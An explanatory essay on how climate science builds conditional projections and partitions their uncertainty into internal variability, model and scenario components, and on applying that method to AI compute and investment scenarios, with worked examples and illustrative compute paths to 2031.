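# Conditional projections and the sources of uncertainty in AI forecasts

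## How climate science makes conditional projections and splits their uncertainty

A conditional projection is a statement of what would happen under stated conditions. Most research on future warming consists of such projections, because the temperature of the 2080s depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit before then, which cannot be predicted from physics. Climate scientists therefore define several possible emissions paths, called scenarios, and calculate the warming for each. They also estimate how much the choice of scenario, differences between climate models, and random climate fluctuations each contribute to the spread in their results.

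Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty. What AI systems can do in 2030 depends partly on how much computing power companies buy, and analysts who agree on that amount may still disagree about what it will produce. AI forecasting has no standard way to separate these two sources of uncertainty. Climate science has had one for well over a decade, along with published tests of where it works and where it fails.

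### Projections, predictions and three sources of uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes climate predictions from climate projections in its glossary (IPCC, 2024). A climate prediction, or forecast, is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. A seasonal forecast, for example, starts from this month's sea temperatures and estimates the coming winter's rainfall. A climate projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions, and the scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realised".

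The difference between a projection and a prediction matters when someone checks the result, because a projection of strong warming under high emissions fails only if emissions are high and the warming does not occur. Even specialists use the terms loosely. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009), the source of the standard method for splitting the uncertainty, has "predictions" in its title but analyses projections in the IPCC's sense.

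Hawkins and Sutton separate three sources of uncertainty. One is internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate that would continue even if nothing outside the system changed. Examples include El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, and a run of cool summers in a country that is slowly getting hotter. Such fluctuations can hide a trend for years. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, describes 100 simulations with a single model and identical emissions. Over the same 11 years, the globe warms in some simulations and cools in others.

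Model uncertainty is the spread between the projections of climate models given the same emissions. When snow and sea ice melt, for example, they uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight and cause further warming. Every serious model includes this effect, but its strength varies between models, so they project different rates of Arctic warming.

Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing which emissions path the world will take. For example, the number of coal-fired power stations still running in 2050 depends on politics and prices. One reason to split the total uncertainty is that climate research can reduce some parts of it but not others. Research can reduce model uncertainty, at least in principle. It can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability only for a few years ahead, by starting the model from the observed state of the ocean, and it cannot reduce scenario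 uncertainty. Hawkins and Sutton wrote partly for funders of climate research, who wanted to know how much uncertainty the research could remove.

In AI forecasting, compute would take the place of emissions. Compute means the computing operations that companies use to train, run or experiment on AI systems. It has grown steeply. In the third quarter of 2026, the AI company Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. R&D compute is the part used for training and experiments rather than for serving users. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses it as the input to its forecasts. Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that gives the same capability for less compute.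 Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so a developer that doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. The gain is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of about a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The counterpart of temperature could be the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, the organisation that devised the measure, estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. A response model is a rule that turns an input path into an outcome, and both climate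 models and AI forecasting models are examples.

### The calculation

Hawkins and Sutton began with 45 simulations of global temperature from 15 climate models, each run under the same high, medium and low emissions scenarios. The simulations came from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups around the world run their own models on shared inputs. Some groups had supplied several runs per scenario, but Hawkins and Sutton used one run per model for each scenario to treat the models equally.

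Their first step was to separate trend from fluctuation within each run. They fitted a fourth-order polynomial to the years 1950 to 2099 by least squares. This is a smooth curve with at most three turning points over the whole century and a half. For model *m*, scenario *s* and year *t*, the simulated temperature *X* then has three parts:

*X*(*m*, *s*, *t*) = *i*(*m*, *s*) + *x*(*m*, *s*, *t*) + *ε*(*m*, *s*, *t*)

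Here *i* is a reference temperature, usually the average for 1971–2000. The smooth change since that period, *x*, represents the forced response, which is the change that emissions and other outside influences cause. The residual *ε* is whatever the smooth curve doesn't capture. Hawkins and Sutton call these residuals "wiggles" in a conference poster from the same year.

The three components follow from these parts, each as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

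- Internal variability, *I*, is the variance of the residuals. Hawkins and Sutton calculated it for each model over all years and scenarios, then averaged over the models. It is a single number that stays the same throughout the century.
- Model uncertainty, *M*, is the variance across the fitted curves of the different models in a given year. They calculated it within each scenario and averaged the three results.
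- Scenario uncertainty, *S*, is the variance across scenario means. They averaged the models' curves within each scenario, which leaves three values for each year, and took the variance of those three.

The total variance for the year is the sum:

*T*(*t*) = *M*(*t*) + *I* + *S*(*t*)

The fractional shares are *M*/*T*, *I*/*T* and *S*/*T*, and they add up to one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models project the following warming for some future decade, ignoring short-term fluctuations.

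| | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 °C | 2 °C |
| Model Q | 2 °C | 4 °C |
| Scenario mean | 1.5 °C | 3 °C |

The variance between the models is 0.25 in the low scenario and 1 in the high one, so *M* is 0.625. The variance between the scenario means, *S*, is 0.5625. The total is 1.1875, which equals the variance of all four numbers. The models account for 53% of it and the scenarios for 47%.

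These are shares of variance, and they can mislead a reader who thinks in degrees of temperature, because the width of an uncertainty range is proportional to the square root of the variance. A source with 10% of the variance would, on its own, produce a range about 32% as wide as the full one.

Hawkins and Sutton gave more weight to models that more closely reproduced the observed warming between the reference period and 2000, which they estimated at 0.25 °C. A model's weight is 1 divided by the sum of the observed warming and the model's error, so a model that missed by 0.25 °C counts half as much as one with no error. The weighting made little difference to the results.

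Projected global temperature was almost the same under all three scenarios until about 2025, a quarter of a century after the scenarios began to diverge, because the climate responds to emissions with a delay. On regional scales, internal variability accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in most places for the first decade ahead. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere and accounted for more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest source over much of the globe, though model uncertainty was still larger near the poles.

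They also divided the total uncertainty by the expected warming to measure how informative a projection is. This ratio falls at first and then rises with time. It was lowest about 40 years ahead for the global mean and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles. It falls because natural fluctuations stay the same size while the warming grows, and it rises later because the scenarios spread apart.

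The estimated size of internal variability depends a good deal on the method. In 2007, Cox and Stephenson used a very simple climate model and put its contribution to this ratio at about 0.4 for 40 years ahead, whereas Hawkins and Sutton later got about 0.1.

### Why repeated runs work better than a fitted curve

This calculation treats the residuals from each polynomial as internal variability and the differences between the fitted curves as model uncertainty. That split is correct only if the polynomials closely follow the forced response. Otherwise, the calculation attributes variance to the wrong source.

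A short fluctuation, such as one hot year in 2031, hardly affects a curve fitted to 150 years of data. But some natural swings, such as those in the Atlantic, last for decades, and a flexible curve will bend to follow them. These swings are then counted as part of the forced response. Because their timing differs between model runs, two models' curves can differ even where their responses to emissions are identical, and that difference is counted as model uncertainty. This makes *M* too large and *I* too small. The error is worst where the forced change is weak, as with rainfall in many regions, because natural swings then account for more of the curve's shape.

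Researchers can avoid the problem by running one model many times with the same emissions but slightly different initial conditions. The small differences grow until each run has its own sequence of weather, with El Niño years and Atlantic fluctuations on different dates. Climate scientists call such a set a single-model initial-condition large ensemble. Because all the runs share the same model and scenario, any difference between them on a given date must be internal variability.

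The average over the members gives the forced response, since fluctuations that fall at different times cancel out, the slow ones included. With *n* independent runs, the noise left in the average has variance *I*/*n*. If every model has its own ensemble, the variance across the ensemble averages is therefore roughly

*M* + *I*/*n*

With 16 runs per model, only a sixteenth of the internal variability remains in the estimate of model uncertainty, and the method assumes nothing about the shape of the trend. The spread across members also gives a separate value of *I* for every decade, so the method can detect whether the climate becomes more or less variable as it warms. The polynomial method fixes *I* at one value in advance. The drawback of a large ensemble is that it requires running a computationally demanding model dozens of times, which few groups had done when Hawkins and Sutton wrote.

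### The test with large ensembles

By 2020 enough groups had run large ensembles to check the older method. In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) did this with seven large ensembles, each from a different model and with 16 to 100 runs. For comparison, they fitted the older method's polynomial to single runs from 28 models in CMIP's fifth phase (CMIP5), under three scenarios, and from 21 models in its sixth (CMIP6), under four. Most of the large ensembles existed only for the highest emissions scenario, so Lehner and colleagues took the scenario uncertainty for them from CMIP5.

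All three data sets showed the same order of sources of uncertainty in decadal average global temperature that Hawkins and Sutton had found. Internal variability matters most at the start. Model uncertainty then grows and dominates the first half of the century, and scenario uncertainty becomes the largest source at about mid-century. The seven ensembles and the 28 CMIP5 models agreed closely, while the CMIP6 models differed more among themselves, largely because some respond very strongly to greenhouse gases.

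Knowing which source of uncertainty is largest on average does little to predict how any two runs will compare. In the IPCC's chart of CMIP6 results for 2041–2060, the slowest-warming simulation under very high emissions warms less than the fastest-warming simulation under very low emissions.

In CMIP6, by contrast, model uncertainty is the largest source of uncertainty in global precipitation throughout the century. It still accounts for more than 60% of the variance in the last decade, against about 45% in CMIP5 and the large ensembles. In most individual places, the choice of scenario never becomes an important source of uncertainty in precipitation. For winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability alone makes up over 70% of the uncertainty even at the end of the century. In the poster by Hawkins and Sutton, internal variability makes up about half of the total uncertainty for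 temperature in most regions over the coming decade, but 60 to 85% for summer rainfall. The largest source of uncertainty therefore depends on the variable, the region and the date, and a claim about which source dominates means little unless it specifies all three.

To measure the error of the polynomial method, Lehner and colleagues took one large ensemble and treated each of its runs as if it came from a different model. They fitted a curve to each run and calculated model uncertainty across the curves. All the runs came from one model, so the true model uncertainty was zero and anything above zero was error in the method. They repeated this with each of the seven ensembles.

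| Outcome | Share of total uncertainty that is error of the method |
|---|---|
| Global temperature | Peaks at about 10% around 2020 (8 to 20%, depending on the ensemble); below 5% by 2040 |
| Global precipitation | Peaks at about 25% in the 2020s; below 5% in all ensembles only by 2100 |
| British Isles temperature | Between 10 and 50% at its largest |
| Sahel summer rainfall | Large, and persists through the century |

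The method therefore works for global temperature, which is what most people cite it for. For local projections it can be badly wrong, overstating model uncertainty as the argument about slow swings implies. On maps of precipitation for the fourth decade ahead, the single-run method attributes an average of 59% of the variance to model uncertainty, compared with 34% for the large ensembles. Anyone who relied on the higher figure would overestimate how much better models could reduce the uncertainty.

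Although the error in each curve can be this large, CMIP5 and the large ensembles agree closely at global scale. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the number of models. With 28 models, the errors in individual curves partly average out, and the estimate of the variance across them stays usable. The errors average out less with 15 models, and would do so very little with even fewer. Lehner and colleagues also tested whether 16 runs are enough for an ensemble by drawing random sets of 16 from the ensemble of 100. The averages of those sets varied far less than the fitted curves had.

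The large ensembles revealed two further difficulties unrelated to curve fitting. One is that the models disagree about the size of internal variability. Its share of the uncertainty in global temperature at the beginning of the century changes by almost 50 percentage points depending on whether it is estimated from the most or the least variable of the seven models. Observations help only a little, because there is only one real climate history to observe. Hawkins and Sutton had already noticed that decade-to-decade fluctuations in their models were about 0.05 °C, more than twice the 0.02 °C they found in the observational record, though the record is so short that 0.02 °C may be too low.

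The shares also depend on when the scenarios start. The CMIP5 scenarios diverge after 2005, and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014. On maps of temperature for the decade 2015–2024, scenario uncertainty averages 31% of the total in CMIP5 and 2% in CMIP6. The gap arises partly because model uncertainty is larger in CMIP6 and partly because the CMIP5 scenarios had been diverging for nine years longer. Shares from two studies can be safely compared only if their scenarios start at the same date.

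### When the effect of a scenario depends on the model

The sum *T* = *M* + *I* + *S* does not account for differences between models that grow with emissions. Real models do differ in this way, because a model that responds strongly to greenhouse gases has more to respond to in a high-emissions scenario. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and scenario.

Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A simple, coherent framework for partitioning uncertainty in climate predictions*, brought it into the calculation by means of the analysis of variance, a standard technique for dividing variation among several causes. In its usual form, the technique writes each simulated value as a sum:

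value = overall mean + scenario effect + model effect + interaction + residual

The scenario effect is a scenario's mean minus the overall mean, and the model effect is a model's mean minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of a model's mean result in a particular scenario after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. The residual is internal variability. When each model has the same number of runs under each scenario, the variances of these terms add up exactly to the total variance.

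In the invented example above, the overall mean is 2.25 °C, and the scenario and model effects are both ±0.75 °C. If these effects simply added, Model P would give 0.75 °C under low emissions and Model Q would give 3.75 °C under high emissions. Their actual values are 1 and 4 °C. Every cell in the table differs from its additive value by 0.25 °C, so the interaction variance is 0.0625, about 5% of the total. Scenario and model account for about 47% each. The 53% that the earlier calculation attributed to model uncertainty combines the model effect and the interaction.

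Yip and colleagues divide model uncertainty in this way, into a part that is the same in every scenario and a part that changes with the scenario. Using a subset of the CMIP3 models, they found that both parts grow over the century. Like Hawkins and Sutton, they found that internal variability stays roughly constant and that scenario uncertainty dominates after 2050. Their method also shows how each model departs from the rest. One model varied unusually widely from scenario to scenario, which an average over scenarios would hide.

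When each model is run only once per scenario, a gap between the actual value and the sum of the separate effects could come from interaction or from chance. Telling them apart requires either repeated runs or an assumption about the chance variation, such as that the underlying trend is smooth.

An interaction depends on the scale of measurement as well as on the models. In the invented table, Model Q gives twice the warming of Model P in both scenarios. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios become equal distances, so the effects of model and scenario add and the interaction disappears.

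Lehner and colleagues accept that the simple sum is strictly invalid, but they keep it because including interactions leads to similar conclusions for climate. Interactions can still affect their results, because they measured model uncertainty only under the highest emissions scenario, and they note that models usually differ slightly less under lower emissions. The effect is small in climate. In the invented table, the same choice would raise the models' share from 53% to 64% without any change to either model. Where response models diverge sharply as inputs grow, the choice of scenario for measuring *M* could determine which source appears largest.

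### What the variances leave out

Even with the interaction included, *M* measures the variance only among models that happen to exist. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Research groups build models for their own purposes and submit what they have, and Hawkins and Sutton chose their 15 only because those had data for all three scenarios. The models are not a random sample of all defensible models, and some share code, so 28 of them provide less evidence than 28 independent models would.

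The resulting range can be too narrow or too wide. Hawkins and Sutton thought theirs was too narrow because their models left out, among other things, the effect of warming on how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. The CMIP6 collection is too wide in at least one respect, because its models cover a wider range of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, than the IPCC considers very likely after weighing all the evidence.

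Lehner and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting the models by how well they reproduce the 1981–2014 warming trend. The weighting reduced model uncertainty, more for CMIP6 than for CMIP5, and brought the two collections closer together. Researchers have not settled how strongly to weight the models or how to handle models that resemble each other.

A collection of models also samples the uncertainty within each model only haphazardly. Every climate model contains numbers that its builders had to choose from a plausible range. *Uncertainty*, a chapter in a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), describes ensembles that vary these numbers systematically within one model. Most CMIP models have no such ensemble, so Lehner and colleagues could not give this source of uncertainty its own term, and its effect is mixed into *M*.

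These quantities measure how far projections lie from one another, not how far they lie from what happens. If every model omits the same process, the models may agree closely, making *M* small, and still all be wrong. Hawkins and Sutton point out that even in weather forecasting, where people can check the results daily, the relation between the spread of the forecasts and the size of their errors is rarely simple. In 2009 hardly anyone had studied this relation for climate.

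A weakness of scenario uncertainty, *S*, is that it depends on which scenarios researchers select, because the scenarios carry no probabilities. Climate scientists dispute whether anyone should assign them. Researchers have chosen a separate set of scenarios for each phase of CMIP, including the seventh. Adding one more path with extreme emissions would raise *S* and lower the share of every other source, even though no one had learned anything new about the future. The IPCC adds that the real world may follow none of the scenarios.

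For the same reason, the average over all scenarios is not a best estimate. It shifts whenever someone adds or drops a scenario, and it is no more likely than any single path. Hawkins and Sutton needed this average to centre their uncertainty ranges, but they warned readers in a footnote not to take it for the best prediction, or even an unbiased one. Their chart still gave that impression, and critics objected. Lehner and colleagues changed the layout in their own version.

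## Writing compute and investment scenarios for AI

AI forecasters have no shared set of compute scenarios like the emissions scenarios that climate modelling groups run. To compare their response models, they would first have to agree on a written compute scenario to use as input.

### What an input scenario must state

A scenario has to specify which compute it covers, because the world's total, one developer's share and the largest data centre grow at different rates. It also needs a start date and a value for every later year.

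Scenarios usually start from spending, and they must make clear what the money buys. According to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, an article on a Brookings Institution scenario, a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion. Computing and networking equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of that, and the building and its power supply account for the rest. Treating the full cost as equipment spending would overestimate the compute by almost half.

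Converting spending into compute requires a price for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same spending would buy 3.7 times as much computing capacity after five years. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's H100 cost $25,000, about twice as much as the earlier A100, and had about three times the capacity. Analysts now commonly measure capacity in H100 equivalents.

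A company can also buy more chips than it has the electricity to run, so the scenario needs a figure for power. Forecasters can check this figure against spending. According to Epoch AI, one 1.1-gigawatt data centre cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. The Brookings campus comes to $41 billion per gigawatt. The consultancy McKinsey expects AI to need $5.2 trillion of investment for 125 additional gigawatts by 2030, which is $42 billion per gigawatt. A scenario that implied $10 billion per gigawatt would almost certainly contain a mistake.

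The split between R&D and serving users determines how much compute can go toward improving future models. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, so R&D took 60%. That share could fall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model of how many tokens (small pieces of text that AI systems process) the world's chips can serve. Supply grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the R&D share fell from 60% to 30% over five years, R&D compute would grow only 2.2-fold a year.

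A policy limit can affect any of these quantities. US export rules partly affect chips per dollar. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with them, and in Epoch AI's sales data it cost $12,000 for about 15% of an H100's computing capacity, more than three times the H100's price per unit of capacity. Refusing to connect data centres to the grid would affect power, and banning very large training runs would affect the R&D share.

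### Input scenarios and outcome scenarios

All of these quantities describe inputs. McKinsey's three investment scenarios, which range from constrained to accelerated demand, are also input scenarios. Outcome scenarios, such as the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that researchers have put to experts, describe how capable AI becomes. They cannot serve as inputs to a response model, because they already specify the result the model is supposed to calculate.

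*AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK's Government Office for Science published in June 2026, describes five futures that officials can use to test their policies. The office built them from six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. One is capability, which includes whether compute, data or algorithms will constrain progress. The 2023 edition grouped these constraints with ownership and access, but the office moved them because they are more directly related to capability.

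Two of the five futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", include limits on compute, but neither gives an amount that a forecaster could enter into a model. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the limits of current AI designs and a shortage of good data. In "Open Frontier", progress slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and restricts compute. Both have a capability score of 1 and almost identical descriptions of their capabilities.

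Slow Burn also combines causes that the climate method would separate. That method would put a shortage of compute in the scenario, while response models would differ on whether current designs will reach a limit. If one score covers both, nobody can work out how much of the uncertainty comes from each. The scenarios still suit their purpose, since an official who is planning for job losses needs a coherent picture of 2030 and has little use for a compute series.

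### Design lessons from the CMIP7 climate scenarios

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents seven emissions scenarios for the next generation of climate models. It names each scenario after its emissions and leaves the temperature for the models to calculate. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) estimated the warming in advance by running a simple climate model with 841 different settings.

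| Scenario | Emissions | Warming in 2100: median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with a rollback of climate policy | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 continue | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Delayed cuts, net-zero CO₂ by about 2100 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts that probably keep warming below 2 °C | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
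| Low-to-Negative | Slower cuts, then large-scale removal of CO₂ | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | As low as plausible | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

The previous set of scenarios, for CMIP6, used historical data up to 2015. Modelling groups did not finish running it until 2020, when several of the projected years had already passed. The new scenarios match recorded emissions up to 2023, stay close to current trends until 2025 and separate from 2026. A delay like CMIP6's would do more harm in AI, where trends change faster. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecast that extrapolated the 2023 rate would soon have been far too high.

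The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are implementing, and leaves out pledges and net-zero targets that have no policy behind them. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely future, because it is meant as a baseline for measuring the effect of new policies. An AI equivalent would count data centres under construction and leave out those only announced. The difference is large, as the Brookings scenario assumes that, by 2032, developers will complete about 183 of the 509 gigawatts of new US capacity announced or planned.

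Van Vuuren and colleagues also asked the teams writing the scenarios to leave out the damage that warming would do to farms and economies, because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. A compute scenario can likewise fix investment in advance, although real investors will react to what AI systems can do.

The choice of what a scenario specifies affects how much uncertainty is attributed to scenarios and how much to models. Earlier climate models received a fixed concentration of CO₂ for each scenario. Most CMIP7 models will instead receive emissions and calculate the concentration themselves, so their disagreement about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb will add to model uncertainty. Similarly, disagreement about future chip prices adds to model uncertainty if an AI scenario specifies dollars, but chip prices are part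 of the scenario if it specifies computing capacity. Two studies could therefore attribute different shares of the total uncertainty to models even if they differed only in which quantity their scenarios specified.

The new set drops the old high-emissions path, SSP5-8.5, which Van Vuuren and colleagues judge implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather used the same simple model to calculate median warming in 2100 for both sets, and found a range of 1.5 to 4.7 °C for the old scenarios and 1.6 to 3.3 °C for the new ones.

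Narrowing the range of scenarios automatically lowers the scenario share, just as adding an extreme path raises it. The variance across the seven medians in the table is 0.39. For the five main CMIP6 scenarios it is about 1.4, using Hausfather's medians of 1.5, 1.8, 3.7 and 4.7 °C and assuming 2.9 °C for the fifth, whose emissions resemble those of the new Medium scenario. If model uncertainty has a variance of 0.27 in both sets, roughly what the Medium scenario's range implies, and we ignore internal variability, the scenario share falls from 84% for the CMIP6 set to 59% for the new one. The real fall would be somewhat smaller, because the models disagree most at high emissions, so dropping the highest path also reduces the variance between models.

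Hausfather estimates that progress in cutting emissions accounts for about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path. The remaining 1 °C exists because SSP5-8.5 was never likely.

### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Van Vuuren and colleagues require each scenario to be plausible, meaning its likelihood is more than negligible, but they assign no probabilities. They argue that doing so would require subjective judgements that many climate researchers do not share. They expect the extreme scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because the High and Very Low scenarios are designed to reach the limits of what is plausible. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods either.

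Even without stated probabilities, an analysis still weights the scenarios. A simple variance across seven scenarios gives each a weight of one-seventh, including those their designers consider less likely.

In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) represent scenario uncertainty with an explicit probability distribution rather than a hand-picked set of scenarios. They began with 10,000 emissions paths based on experts' estimates of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They ran each path through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, which produced about ten million equally probable outcomes. The median warming in 2100 was 2.8 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.7 to 4.2 °C.

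The "8.5" in SSP5-8.5 refers to radiative forcing, the extra heat the planet absorbs, in watts per square metre. About 0.5% of the outcomes exceeded that level in 2100. Only 0.03% of the emissions paths had higher emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, but lower emissions can cause the same forcing if the land and oceans absorb less carbon than expected. In AI, too, the probability of a spending path would differ from the probability of the resulting amount of compute, because chip prices are also uncertain.

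The history of the 8.5 level shows how easily people can mistake a set of scenarios for a probability distribution. In 2007 its designers chose it to represent the top 10% of the scenarios then available. Nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the choice did not imply a 10% chance that the world would exceed that level.

Sarofim and colleagues still recommend running the unlikely high path. It lets researchers estimate damage over a wider range of temperatures, and it can represent conditions that may arrive after 2100, since the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts rises to about 7% by 2150. They acknowledge that the probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate, and their figures can be no better than the expert judgements behind the emissions paths.

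The record of AI compute growth is short, and the growth rate more than halved after 2023, so experts would have little basis for a detailed distribution. A workable compromise is to publish the scenarios without probabilities, let users choose their own weights, and report how the shares change with those weights.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", covers the capacity of the chips sold each quarter. That doubling time is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year, and both larger production volumes and more powerful chips contribute to it. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

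Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has newer figures, from November 2026. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the two leading developers' spending grew faster. The last column below shows the total growth if each rate continued for five years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| World capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 119-fold |
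| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 3,125-fold |

The largest five-year figure is more than 30 times the smallest, so a scenario of "continued growth" means little unless the writer specifies which quantity is growing. These trends cannot all last, because a developer's compute is part of the world's compute and cannot keep growing faster than the total.

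In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year. Together, the two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and kept growing at that rate while the world total tripled each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow no faster than chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year.

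### What limits the growth

In the near term, the main limit is the supply of chips. Chip production became a binding constraint in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Manufacturers need years to build new capacity, and the research firm Omdia expects the bottlenecks to last until at least 2027, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026).

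Money is the next limit. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, these companies have to draw on savings or outside finance to keep expanding.

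In 2025, Epoch AI also argued that lead times would slow growth. A lead time is the time from planning a project to using the resulting model. Developers can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, each of which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time.

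Longer lead times matter because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They are more likely to fund one expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer construction also means a longer wait for evidence. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030 at that rate, but that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. A delay of that size assumes that investors wait at every step. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, which would lengthen any single project by less than two years.

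Epoch AI discusses several ways the delay could be shorter. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Better benchmarks might also show investors what a model is worth before its release. The slowdown had not appeared at OpenAI by 2026, when the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the longest delays begin only when the industry needs new factories.

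### A published example: Epoch AI's model-count tool

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) comes close to the format of climate projections. It projects how many notable AI models will have used more than a given amount of training compute, which matters for laws that apply above a compute threshold.

The tool has three scenarios. In the median one, current trends continue and the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative one, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters under construction, and investment levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive one, investors expect widespread automation and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion. The tool projects that 61 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030 in the conservative scenario, 235 in the median and 528 in the aggressive.

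Each scenario also has an 80% interval, so the tool shows uncertainty within scenarios as well as between them. The intervals reflect uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute among models. Because the scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models and the number close to the largest training run, comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of investment.

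Epoch AI also checked whether the scenarios were physically reasonable. The first versions of the median and aggressive paths implied an unreasonable demand for power in 2030, so the researchers reduced the investment in both.

The conservative path already looks too low. If equipment makes up two-thirds of a data centre's cost, as in the Brookings breakdown, the $35 billion site contains about $24 billion of equipment. That is most of what the path projects for 2030.

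### Four compute paths to 2031

The following four illustrative paths show the world's total AI computing capacity, with the end of 2026 set to 1. If capacity grows 2.5-fold during 2026, the chips added that year make up 0.6 of that total. In all four paths, no old chips are retired. The leading developer's share of world capacity and the fraction of its capacity used for R&D also stay constant, so its R&D compute grows by the same factor as the total.

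| Path | Capacity added each year | Total at end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Grows 2.5-fold a year | 98 |
| Slower growth | Grows twofold a year | 38 |
| Policy cap | Grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028, then stays constant | 17.5 |
| Investment bust | Grows 2.5-fold in 2027, falls 35% in 2028, then grows 30% a year | 8.5 |

The continued-growth scenario extends the trend since 2024. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending must grow 1.9-fold a year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to about $14 trillion in 2031. That is roughly 14% of current world output, so the scenario is plausible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then. The world's AI power demand would also grow 23-fold, from an assumed 20 gigawatts to about 460, if computing capacity per watt rises by about a third each year, as OpenAI's has. The scenario is still worth modeling for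 the reasons that Sarofim and colleagues give, but anyone who uses it should report the shares both with and without it.

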